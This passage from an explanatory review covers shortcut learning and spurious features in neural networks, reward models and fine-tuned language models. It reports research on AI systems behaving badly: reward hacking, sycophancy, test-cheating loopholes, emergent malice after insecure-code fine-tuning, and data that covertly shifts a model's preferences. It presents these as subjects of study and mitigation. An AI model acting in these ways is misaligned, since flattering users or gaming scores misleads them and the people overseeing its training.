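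Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also passed 90% when every bird in the Waterbirds training data matched its background. They first trained the network to represent an object in nearly the same way whatever scene they pasted it into. For Waterbirds, the objects and scenes came from the same kinds of bird and background photographs that make up the dataset, so the network had seen birds on mismatched backgrounds before it trained on Waterbirds.

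## Reward models and the fine-tuning of language models

A language model's answers have no factual label like the one on a bird photograph, because nobody can write down a rule for which answers are good. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same question, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

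If r(A) is the score of an answer A, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer A₁ to A₂, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(A₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A₁) − r(A₂)))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training minimizes ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. This is the same loss as in the two-weight model, applied to differences between answers. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward model that measures length fits people's choices as well as one that measures quality.

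In real preference data, surface features such as length match quality only partly. Thorough answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so length carries some information about quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' biases towards length, extra paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on hard test pairs that control for style.

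People's choices are also only a proxy for what the developer wants. Like readers voting for helpful reviews, people may choose some answers *because* the answers are long or flattering. Collecting more choices of the same kind would not correct this, so the developer needs another source of information about quality.

Even a slight bias matters, because the language model trains to raise the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of this training, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β). Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. At β = 0.02, the value in one of the paper's experiments, an answer that scores 0.1 higher because of its length becomes about 150 times more likely than it was, relative to an equally good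 short answer.

### Causal rubrics and ties

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to supply the missing information about quality. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. Gemini lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these attributes, changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
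3. The experimenters attach an unrelated question to pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and label each pair a tie.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original pairs.

The second step resembles a label-flipping edit of a film review. It can strengthen a spurious feature, since a clearer version of an answer may also be longer. The ties are meant to prevent this. Two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless in reply to a question about tax, but one is still longer than the other. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

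½ ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ ln(1 + e^d),

which is smallest at d = 0. Suppose a reward model gives weight *a* to quality and *b* to length, and the better answer is one unit longer in every ranked pair. The loss on the ranked pairs depends only on a + b. In the ties the difference in quality is zero, so d is b or −b, and the loss is smallest when b is zero. The ties therefore separate two features that are coextensive in all the ranked pairs, and nobody has to name length as the spurious one.

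However, a network could fit both the ranked pairs and the ties by learning to detect off-topic answers and ignoring length only for those.

Srivastava and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in four categories. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons:

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
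|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety category, and it does slightly worse than RRM on the other three categories combined. In a second version, where the network reads both answers at once, Crome beats RRM in every category and averages 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM.

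Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of what a safe or correct answer looks like, rather than from the reward model learning to ignore style. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome still beat RRM, by 85.2% to 82.5%. But Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model, so it could also have passed on knowledge.

The benchmark reWordBench tests style more directly by altering text in ways that preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 alterations. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM, so Crome already had most of its lead over RRM on ordinary text.

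Leaving out the ties made Crome worse on both benchmarks. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style. Both answers in such a tie are on topic, so a network can't fit it by ignoring style only in off-topic answers. The reWordBench result is consistent with some networks doing that when trained on ties with unrelated questions, though the two kinds of tie differ in other ways too.

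Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers from a language model, and GPT-4 judged the picks. With four answers to choose from, Crome's pick beat the ordinary reward model's 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 answers, it won 45% of the time and lost 22%. Ties were less common with 32 answers, but the ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one.

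### Dividing the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, without changing the preference data. The score depends only on the first part, and a penalty limits how much information that part carries. A separate component predicts people's choices from the second part. Training reverses the gradient from this component, so the network learns to remove whatever helps the prediction from the second part. Another component reconstructs the whole representation from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information.

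The method is meant to put quality in the first part and length and flattery in the second, but its objective doesn't identify length as spurious. If length predicts people's choices, keeping it in the first part lowers the loss, and the reversed gradient pushes it out of the second. The method therefore has no principled way to separate features that always occur together, and any success with features that are only partly correlated must come from the penalty and the course of training.

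It did have some success. On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred solutions by length and compared the average scores of the groups. The standard deviation was only 0.03 for their method. Other reward models varied much more and tended to score longer solutions *lower*. (The comparison assumes that the models' scores have similar scales.)

Their test of flattery really concerns a fixed phrase. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, it is the preferred one 94% of the time, about as often as backgrounds match birds in Waterbirds. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it carried no information:

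| Reward model | Accuracy with the phrase | Change from a model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | −11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points |
| Divided representation | 70.6% | −1.7 points |

If an ordinary reward model always chose the answer with the phrase when only one answer had it, it would score about 62%. The actual score was slightly lower, so the phrase probably determined the model's choice in most of those pairs.

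InfoRM, which uses an information penalty but doesn't divide the representation, achieves most of the improvement in resisting a planted phrase. But when Yang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics with InfoRM as the reward, the language model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. It reached 67.8% with the ordinary reward model and 74.0% with the divided one. A reward model's resistance to a planted phrase is therefore a poor predictor of how a language model will perform after training on its scores.

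### Moving from one bias to another

Removing one bias can lead the language model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

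Lamparth and colleagues explain that the length penalty kept the model from raising its score with longer answers, so training instead reinforced confident wording, which also raised the score. Short answers also leave less room for hedging, so brevity could directly explain part of the shift to confident wording.

One paper proves that no test on a fixed collection of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model's score removed a bias, made the score rely on another feature instead, or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A language model trained on the corrected score may write answers unlike any in the collection, so the paper recommends checking those new answers for length, confidence and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). It surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to show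 that it had removed a bias.

A correction can also strengthen the correlation it was meant to reduce. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an adjustment for length raised the rank correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model, on data from outside the adjustment's original setting.

### Consistency training after a shortcut

Developers also fine-tune language models on the models' own outputs. *Consistency training* encourages a model to give similar outputs across different samples, wordings or formats, usually without human labels. Africa and Mani (2026) tested how it affects a model that has already learned a shortcut, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*.

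Africa and Mani took restaurant reviews and kept only the positive ones that mentioned ambiance and the negative ones that didn't. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to predict the sentiment of 2,019 of these reviews. Each model then labelled more reviews, using methods such as choosing its most confident answer out of three or revising a first draft, and was trained on those labels. They tested the models before and after this self-training on 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern, and counted how often the predictions followed the mention of ambiance.

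Reliance on ambiance fell in about half of the 173 runs and rose in about as many. For the methods that generate labels, the average change was −0.3 percentage points. Two other methods train a model to respond similarly to a prompt whether or not it contains a misleading cue. One raised reliance by an average of 9.5 points and the other lowered it by 13.2, but neither change was statistically significant.

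This makes sense because the new labels don't favour the intended feature. A model that follows ambiance labels cases by their ambiance when the features disagree, and cases where the features agree get the same label whichever feature the model follows.

Other unwanted behaviours did change systematically. Consistency training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy in only 25%. The sycophantic models had trained on conversations in which users proposed correct solutions and the assistant confirmed them, so agreeing with the user always coincided with being right. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it takes much the same form across tasks, while reward hacking varies. When they trained each model on its own single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or selecting answers, reward hacking still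 fell but sycophancy did not rise. An instruction-tuned Llama model also showed almost no increase in sycophancy.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the correlation in the fine-tuning data but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, which the developer removes after training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the trained model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

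Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, independently tested the idea on the ambiance shortcut. During training, they told a Llama model that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. The best version, tested without the instruction on reviews with the correlation reversed, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and testing doesn't by itself explain the result.

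The method also limits *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time. A Spanish training answer then adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss, and the gradient on the log-odds of Spanish has size 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, the added loss and the gradient are both about 0.01. The instruction doesn't make capitals less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

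The evidence mostly supports this explanation. Instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training usually prevented it better afterwards, with a correlation of 0.90 for the ambiance shortcut and 0.57 to 0.69 in three other settings. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals. The explanation fits less well with a base model that Wichers and colleagues trained on code that cheats on tests. None of their instructions made the model cheat before training, but they still reduced cheating afterwards.

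Inoculation serves the same purpose as decorrelation but leaves the correlation in the data. Every training review that mentions ambiance is still positive, and every prompt includes the instruction. Three dispositions fit these data equally well: judging the reviewer's opinion, always relying on mentions of ambiance, and relying on them only when told to. The instruction affects which disposition training reaches by drawing on what the model already understands about instructions. Balanced data would make the shortcut useless, whereas inoculation can leave it in place but make its use depend on a prompt.

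Several results fit this last possibility. Wichers and colleagues' inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without the instruction when the instruction was restored. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when given the training instruction and almost never without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models still misbehaved under some other system prompts, including harmless ones.

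Small changes in wording also matter. In a sycophancy test by Wichers and colleagues, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "behave" was replaced with "respond". The developer also has to know the unwanted trait in advance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels training examples by how they were evaluated, so that a model might generalize to stricter evaluation, but it reports only small initial experiments.

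### Predicting which traits fine-tuning instils

When training data fits several traits, developers want to know which one the model will learn. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tunes models on answers that show a trait in one domain and measures how often it appears in others. Across several model families, the rates in different domains often follow a straight line after a transformation that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. This helps developers estimate how far a known trait will spread, but they still have to know which trait to measure. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on some values produces behaviour that reflects others, and cites a finding that training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

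Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such side effects before any training. They used datasets that shift a model's preferences although neither people nor language models can see any connection to them in the text. Their method averages the model's internal representations of the data, then adds a multiple of this average to its representations as it answers test questions. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming each favourite were:

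| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. The prediction for Reagan is in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result. A developer couldn't choose the best multiple without already knowing how training would turn out.

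## Testing which feature a trained network uses, and what it keeps

A classifier that labels the duck in the forest "landbird" may still have recognized the duck. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to its "waterbird" score and a landbird subtracts 2, while a water background adds 3 and a land background subtracts 3. The duck in the forest then scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is "landbird". Replacing the duck with a robin would lower the score to −5, so the classifier does use the bird, but the background has a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where a network's score for a whole photograph was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

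Three kinds of test bring out different parts of this:

| Test | What the tester does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Trains a small classifier to predict the feature from the network's internal numbers | The network contains information about the feature |
| Altering | Changes the feature and leaves everything else alone | The feature affects the output |
| Conflict | Presents separating cases, such as the duck in the forest | Which feature prevails |

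A feature that affects the output must be present in the network in some form, but a network can contain a feature without using it. A network can also use a feature, such as the bird here, even though its output follows another feature whenever the two conflict.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A reading test uses a small classifier called a *probe*, which usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers that one layer produces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Testers therefore also train the probe on a control task, such as predicting labels randomly assigned to words. If it does well on that too, its success with the real feature is little evidence that the network represents it. The survey also warns that a linear probe can miss a feature that is present, for instance if the network stores it as the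 XOR of two numbers.

Testers can also alter a feature inside the network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes shifting the model's activations until the probe's output changes, then checking whether the model acts differently.

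Reading a network's internal activity and altering it often lead to different conclusions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's internal activity into many components. Removing components that affected both the probe and the model's true-or-false answers flipped those answers much more often than removing the same number that affected only the probe. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes could read hierarchical relations between concepts from all four models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, changing activity along the directions they found only weakly affected the model's words.

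### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier is also a weighted sum. In Kirichenko and colleagues' image network, the earlier layers turn a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the last layer combines these into a label using weights. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way on correlated data, then replaced the last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers from every group. For Waterbirds, this set had about 500 photographs. Because there were more weights than photographs, they added a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and they averaged the results over ten random balanced subsets.

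| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Refitting did about as well as group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it was 3 points behind. It needed group labels only for the small set. It also worked when the original network had been trained without any exceptions, raising worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

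The new last layer can only reweight the features it gets from the earlier layers, so those layers must have contained enough information about the intended feature. The original network had kept both features but weighted them badly. The experimenters found the same result when they swapped the roles and trained a network to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. When bird and background always matched in the training data, the network's worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, but it reached 92.7% on pictures of the background alone.

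The benefit of refitting the last layer depends mostly on how balanced the new data is. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting sometimes helps even on unbalanced data. When the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, refitting was no better than ordinary training. Better-balanced data raised worst-group accuracy a great deal, and worse-balanced data lowered it. The experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that refitting helps because the network has not already fitted the held-out examples.

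### Where the intended feature came from

A successful refit shows that the intended feature is in the network, but not that training on the correlated data put it there. The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network trained only on ImageNet, it reached 88.7%. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9% after refitting, so most of the ability to recognize birds came from the earlier training. CelebA has far more photographs, and a network trained on it from random weights could learn the intended feature and reached 85.0% after refitting.

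They ran a similar check on the images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of another picture. They trained networks on the digits alone, then refitted the last layer to classify the lower picture, which these networks had never seen. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% when the lower picture was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Networks trained on both pictures, with the top digit always matching the class of the lower picture, did clearly better only when the lower picture was another digit (99%). So for clothing and vehicles, the refit gives no evidence that fully correlated training taught the network anything about the intended feature. When the top digit matched in 95% or 99% of training images, the networks did better than the digit-only networks on all three tasks.

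Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost by training on skewed data a new last layer can recover. They trained networks on images in which the spurious feature matched the label more than 99% of the time, then trained alternative last layers on images without this skew. Across three image datasets and four kinds of network, all pretrained on ImageNet, the alternative last layer recovered 67% to 88% of the lost accuracy. For one network on Waterbirds, the skew raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%, and a last layer trained without the skew would reduce it to about 7.4%. The remaining loss comes from earlier layers that no longer represent the bird as well.

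In the reverse experiment, the earlier layers were trained on clean images and only the last layer on skewed ones. On Waterbirds, this caused at most 0.6% of the total harm from the skew. This suggests that the last layer relies on the background only when the earlier layers have also learned to make it prominent, so bad weighting in the last layer is not the whole problem. The last layer is therefore a good place to repair a shortcut, even though the shortcut develops across the whole network.

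For some shortcuts, refitting only the last layer helps less than training the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ImageNet network classified these images by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

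### Noisy and unnecessary features

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, offer a theory of when refitting works. In their model, the label equals the intended feature plus noise of variance *c*, and the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance *s*. Ordinary training gives the two features weights of

s/(s + c) and c/(s + c),

so the noisier feature gets less weight. In new data, the spurious feature is pure noise.

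In the simplest case, the earlier layers pass on only this weighted mixture, a single number, so refitting can only rescale it. Restoring the intended feature to full strength also magnifies the noise from the spurious one, which makes the squared error 1 + c/s times the best possible. That is 1.25 times if c = 0.25 and s = 1, and 5 times if c = 1 and s = 0.25. A refit can reduce this error somewhat by scaling up less, but it then underestimates the label. For wider two-layer linear networks, Ye and colleagues prove that the error approaches at most 1 + c/s times the best possible when the intended feature is less noisy than the spurious one, but can be far above the best when the intended feature is much noisier.

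The experiments added noise by flipping labels and compared two refits, one on a network trained on the correlated data and one on the same network before that training. With stacked digits and objects, training on the correlated data helped by up to 6.7 points when the intended feature was less noisy, and hurt by up to 12 points when it was noisier. On Waterbirds, where 5% of backgrounds are mismatched, it helped by 1.8 points with no flipped labels and hurt by 5.5 points with 10% flipped.

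With 10% of labels flipped, refitting on Waterbirds still gave 87.6% accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds. This is a milder effect than the theory is sometimes taken to predict, which is that refitting fails unless the intended feature is the less noisy one. The failure was in the training before refitting, which left the network with poorer features than it had started with. Keeping a quarter of the features frozen throughout that training raised that accuracy to 92.4%.

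A network can also fail to learn a noise-free intended feature because other features are enough to predict the labels. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to classify pictures of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. Each picture came with a handwritten digit, and one digit appeared only with cars and cats, the other only with trucks and dogs. The network could therefore get every label right from the digit and whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle, and it learned to do so. When a dog appeared with the digit for cars and cats, the network called it a cat 99% of the time.

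| Network | Correct label | Correct about animal or vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with matching digits | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| The same, with the last layer refitted | 68.1% | 97.6% |
| Trained on the pictures alone | 87.8% | 98.3% |

The test paired digits and pictures independently, so the digit was misleading half the time, which explains the 49%. Refitting closed only about half of the gap to the network that had never seen digits. It did not need to restore the distinction between animals and vehicles, because training had rewarded that distinction throughout. But once the network could read the digit, telling a cat from a dog did not lower the loss further, and much of the information needed to do so was missing from the last layer's inputs.

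### Finding shortcuts and checking that a model uses them

In all these experiments, the designers knew the spurious feature beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers, in four steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern. One such pattern is "the second sentence contains a negation word".
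2. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, 625 proposals shrank to 10.
3. A conflict test looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier still leans towards the label that the pattern suggests.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real examples while keeping the meaning that determines the label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the suggested label falls reliably, the pattern counts as verified.

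The fourth step resembles painting the plasticine mice, since it changes one property and tries to hold the rest fixed. The results were:

| Task | Classifier | Patterns edited | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
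| Short film-review sentences | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| Full film reviews | BERT | 8 | 0 |

For BERT, that makes 19 of 33 patterns, but the share varies so much by task that the total means little. The patterns are also the top-ranked ones that passed the filter, not a random sample of those in the data.

The two sentence-pair rows show why the fourth step is needed. All ten patterns passed the conflict test for both classifiers, but editing confirmed only six for RoBERTa. Real examples that contain a misleading pattern also differ from the rest in many ways, some of which could have caused the errors. Removing overlapping words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

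The pattern most strongly linked to a label was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present, but neither classifier passed the test for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example because the test may have had too few cases to detect an effect. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and the average shift they report for it, 7.4 points, is as large as for some verified patterns.

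The zeros for film reviews show that the classifier doesn't depend on the particular words tested, but it could still be using them. The patterns there were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent", which reviewers use to express an opinion. An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive leaves other evidence in place, so a classifier that adds up all the evidence would hardly change its answer.

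For toxic comments, the largest shift, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", but a comment without its insult may really be less toxic. People who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the editor removed them all at once, so each shift is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. With stricter edits that removed only one pattern, nine of the ten held up for BERT.

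The patterns can also define the groups for a last-layer refit, without anyone labeling them by hand. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko's team got with human labels. On a sentence-pair test set where overlapping words are misleading, refitting the last layer gave no improvement, while a method that retrained the whole network gained 12.6 points.

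### Features that remain after a network stops following them

Refitting the last layer doesn't change the earlier layers, so information about the background stays in them. Methods that retrain more of the network don't seem to remove it either. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, probed networks after seven kinds of treatment, including last-layer refitting, group DRO and four "unlearning" methods designed to make the spurious feature unreadable. Among birds of the same kind, a linear probe could identify the background 85.0% of the time after ordinary training and 84.6% on average after treatment. Treatment made just as little difference on CelebA and a dataset of dogs.

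Their own test checks whether the last layer still responds to the background information that remains. It finds the direction that separates land from water backgrounds among birds of one kind, triples each photograph's component in that direction and passes the result to the unchanged last layer. If the last layer gave the background no weight, the tripling would not change the score. Suppose instead that the bird now contributes 3 to the score and the background 1. When the background points to the wrong class, the network is still right, by 3 − 1 = 2. Tripling the background's contribution brings the score to 3 − 3 = 0, and any further increase would make the network fail again.

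Networks retrained on balanced data barely changed under this test. Last-layer refitting and group DRO often degraded less than the unlearning methods, though not on every dataset. In the unlearned networks, worst-group accuracy often fell sharply and the errors caused by following the background returned, especially on Waterbirds. A tripled background may be stronger than any real photograph would produce, so a network that fails this test will not necessarily fail in use, but failing does show that the shortcut was still connected to the output.

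Lu and Ji change no weights, so their test is only indirect evidence about whether later training would revive a shortcut. They cite experiments in which relearning brought back whole classes that a network had supposedly forgotten. The refitting results also suggest that a shortcut could return. Refitting on a few hundred balanced photographs is enough to shift the last layer's weight to the bird. The procedure doesn't favour intended features over spurious ones, so refitting on matched photographs should be able to shift the weight back. The drop that Hill and colleagues found with worse-balanced data is consistent with this, although their networks had not first stopped using the spurious feature.

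Refitting starts the last layer afresh, however, whereas a designer who fine-tunes a corrected network on new data starts from its existing weights. The two-weight model suggests that this makes a large difference. Suppose the spurious weight b is zero, the intended weight is a, and the new data are fully matched. The gradient then pushes b upwards with a strength of

1 / (1 + e^a).

The push is 0.5 when a = 0, but only 0.018 when a = 4. If the intended feature is right only 90% of the time, the push is 0.18 even at the best weight for that feature, ten times as strong as at a = 4 above. A retained shortcut is therefore most likely to return where the intended feature leaves errors that the shortcut can correct.

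## From a broken correlation to a claim about what training selected for

Suppose a designer adds ducks in forests and robins on lakes to the matched photographs, and the new network does much better on such pictures. The natural conclusion is that training selected for recognizing birds, and that the network now goes by the bird. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. The designer adds separating cases and labels them by the intended feature.
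2. Following the spurious feature instead of the intended one now raises the loss.
3. Training therefore weakens the disposition to follow the spurious feature.
4. So training selected for following the intended feature rather than the spurious one.
5. So the intended feature is what the model follows.

Step 4 is about causes in the past, while step 5 is about what the finished network will do in cases it hasn't met.

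### How the new examples affect training

Step 1 depends on the labels being correct. If an edited film review is still negative but is labeled "positive", it counts against the intended feature. For some language models and prompts, human judges found that more than half of the edits to film reviews failed in this way.

Step 2 is true of each separating case alone, since a model that follows the background gets the duck in the forest wrong, but it can be false of the average loss, which is what training lowers. Suppose again that the bird is right 90% of the time, because leaves hide some birds, and that the background is right 95% of the time. The best model that uses only the bird has an average loss of 0.33, and the best model that uses only the background has a loss of 0.20, so following the background gives a lower loss even though the data contain plenty of separating cases. If the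 designer makes the backgrounds random, the background model's loss rises to 0.69 and step 2 holds. In general, step 2 is true only when the spurious feature is less reliable than the intended one, and the spurious feature remains somewhat useful until the data are balanced.

The word "weakens" in step 3 is often inaccurate. In the two-weight model, the spurious weight levels off while the intended weight keeps growing, so only the spurious weight's share of the total shrinks. A larger network can memorize the exceptions, which leaves no gradient to change its response to other photographs. Even when a response does weaken, the cause may be a penalty on squared weights, which shrinks helpful and harmful responses alike, rather than the separating cases. The designer could check this by training a second network with the same penalty but no separating cases, and seeing whether the response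 to the background shrinks as much.

### Selection for one feature rather than another

The words "rather than" limit the claim in step 4. Training images of ducks in forests can explain why a network came to follow the bird rather than the background, but not why it came to follow the bird rather than the shape of the bill, because bird and bill appear together in forests too.

Biological claims about selection for a trait have the same limit. Artiga discusses an example from Goode and Griffiths, the polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, but a warm coat that wasn't heavy would have. So the coat was selected for warmth rather than weight. But if warm coats also kept out water, this comparison would not show whether that had helped too.

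The coat is an easy case because its weight didn't help the bears. Artiga argues that Sober's distinction separates causes of success from things that merely accompany them, but can't single out one property when several caused the success. When every photograph's background matches its bird, responding to the bird and responding to the background both lower the loss, so if a network does both, training selected for both. On balanced data, following the background no longer lowers the average loss, which makes it more like the coat's weight, a property that accompanied success without contributing to it.

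Step 4 also depends on which dispositions the network could form. A network too small to tell a duck from a robin would learn neither feature from balanced photographs, so it would make no sense to say that training had selected for one of them. Butterfly breeders had a similar problem when they selected for eyespots of different colours and got almost no response. Likewise, if the Waterbirds networks hadn't already been trained on ImageNet, the gradient from the same photographs would have had much less to strengthen.

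### Two rivals at once

Designers usually have more than one spurious feature to worry about. Suppose that waterbirds in the training photographs tend to have water behind them and also tend to appear in bright light. The designer breaks each correlation separately, by adding waterbirds on land in bright light and waterbirds on water in dim light, with corresponding landbirds. The table shows the waterbirds, with a plus for every feature that points to "waterbird":

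| Photograph | Bird | Background | Light | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything agrees | + | + | + | + |
| Background disagrees | + | − | + | + |
| Light disagrees | + | + | − | + |
| Both disagree | + | − | − | − |

The new training data contain the first three kinds of photograph. A model that follows the bird classifies them all correctly, and so does a model that follows the majority. The majority model passes a test with ducks in bright forests and another with ducks on dim lakes, and it fails only on a duck in a dim forest. Steps 1 and 2 hold for each rival, and a designer who tested the rivals one at a time would wrongly accept step 5.

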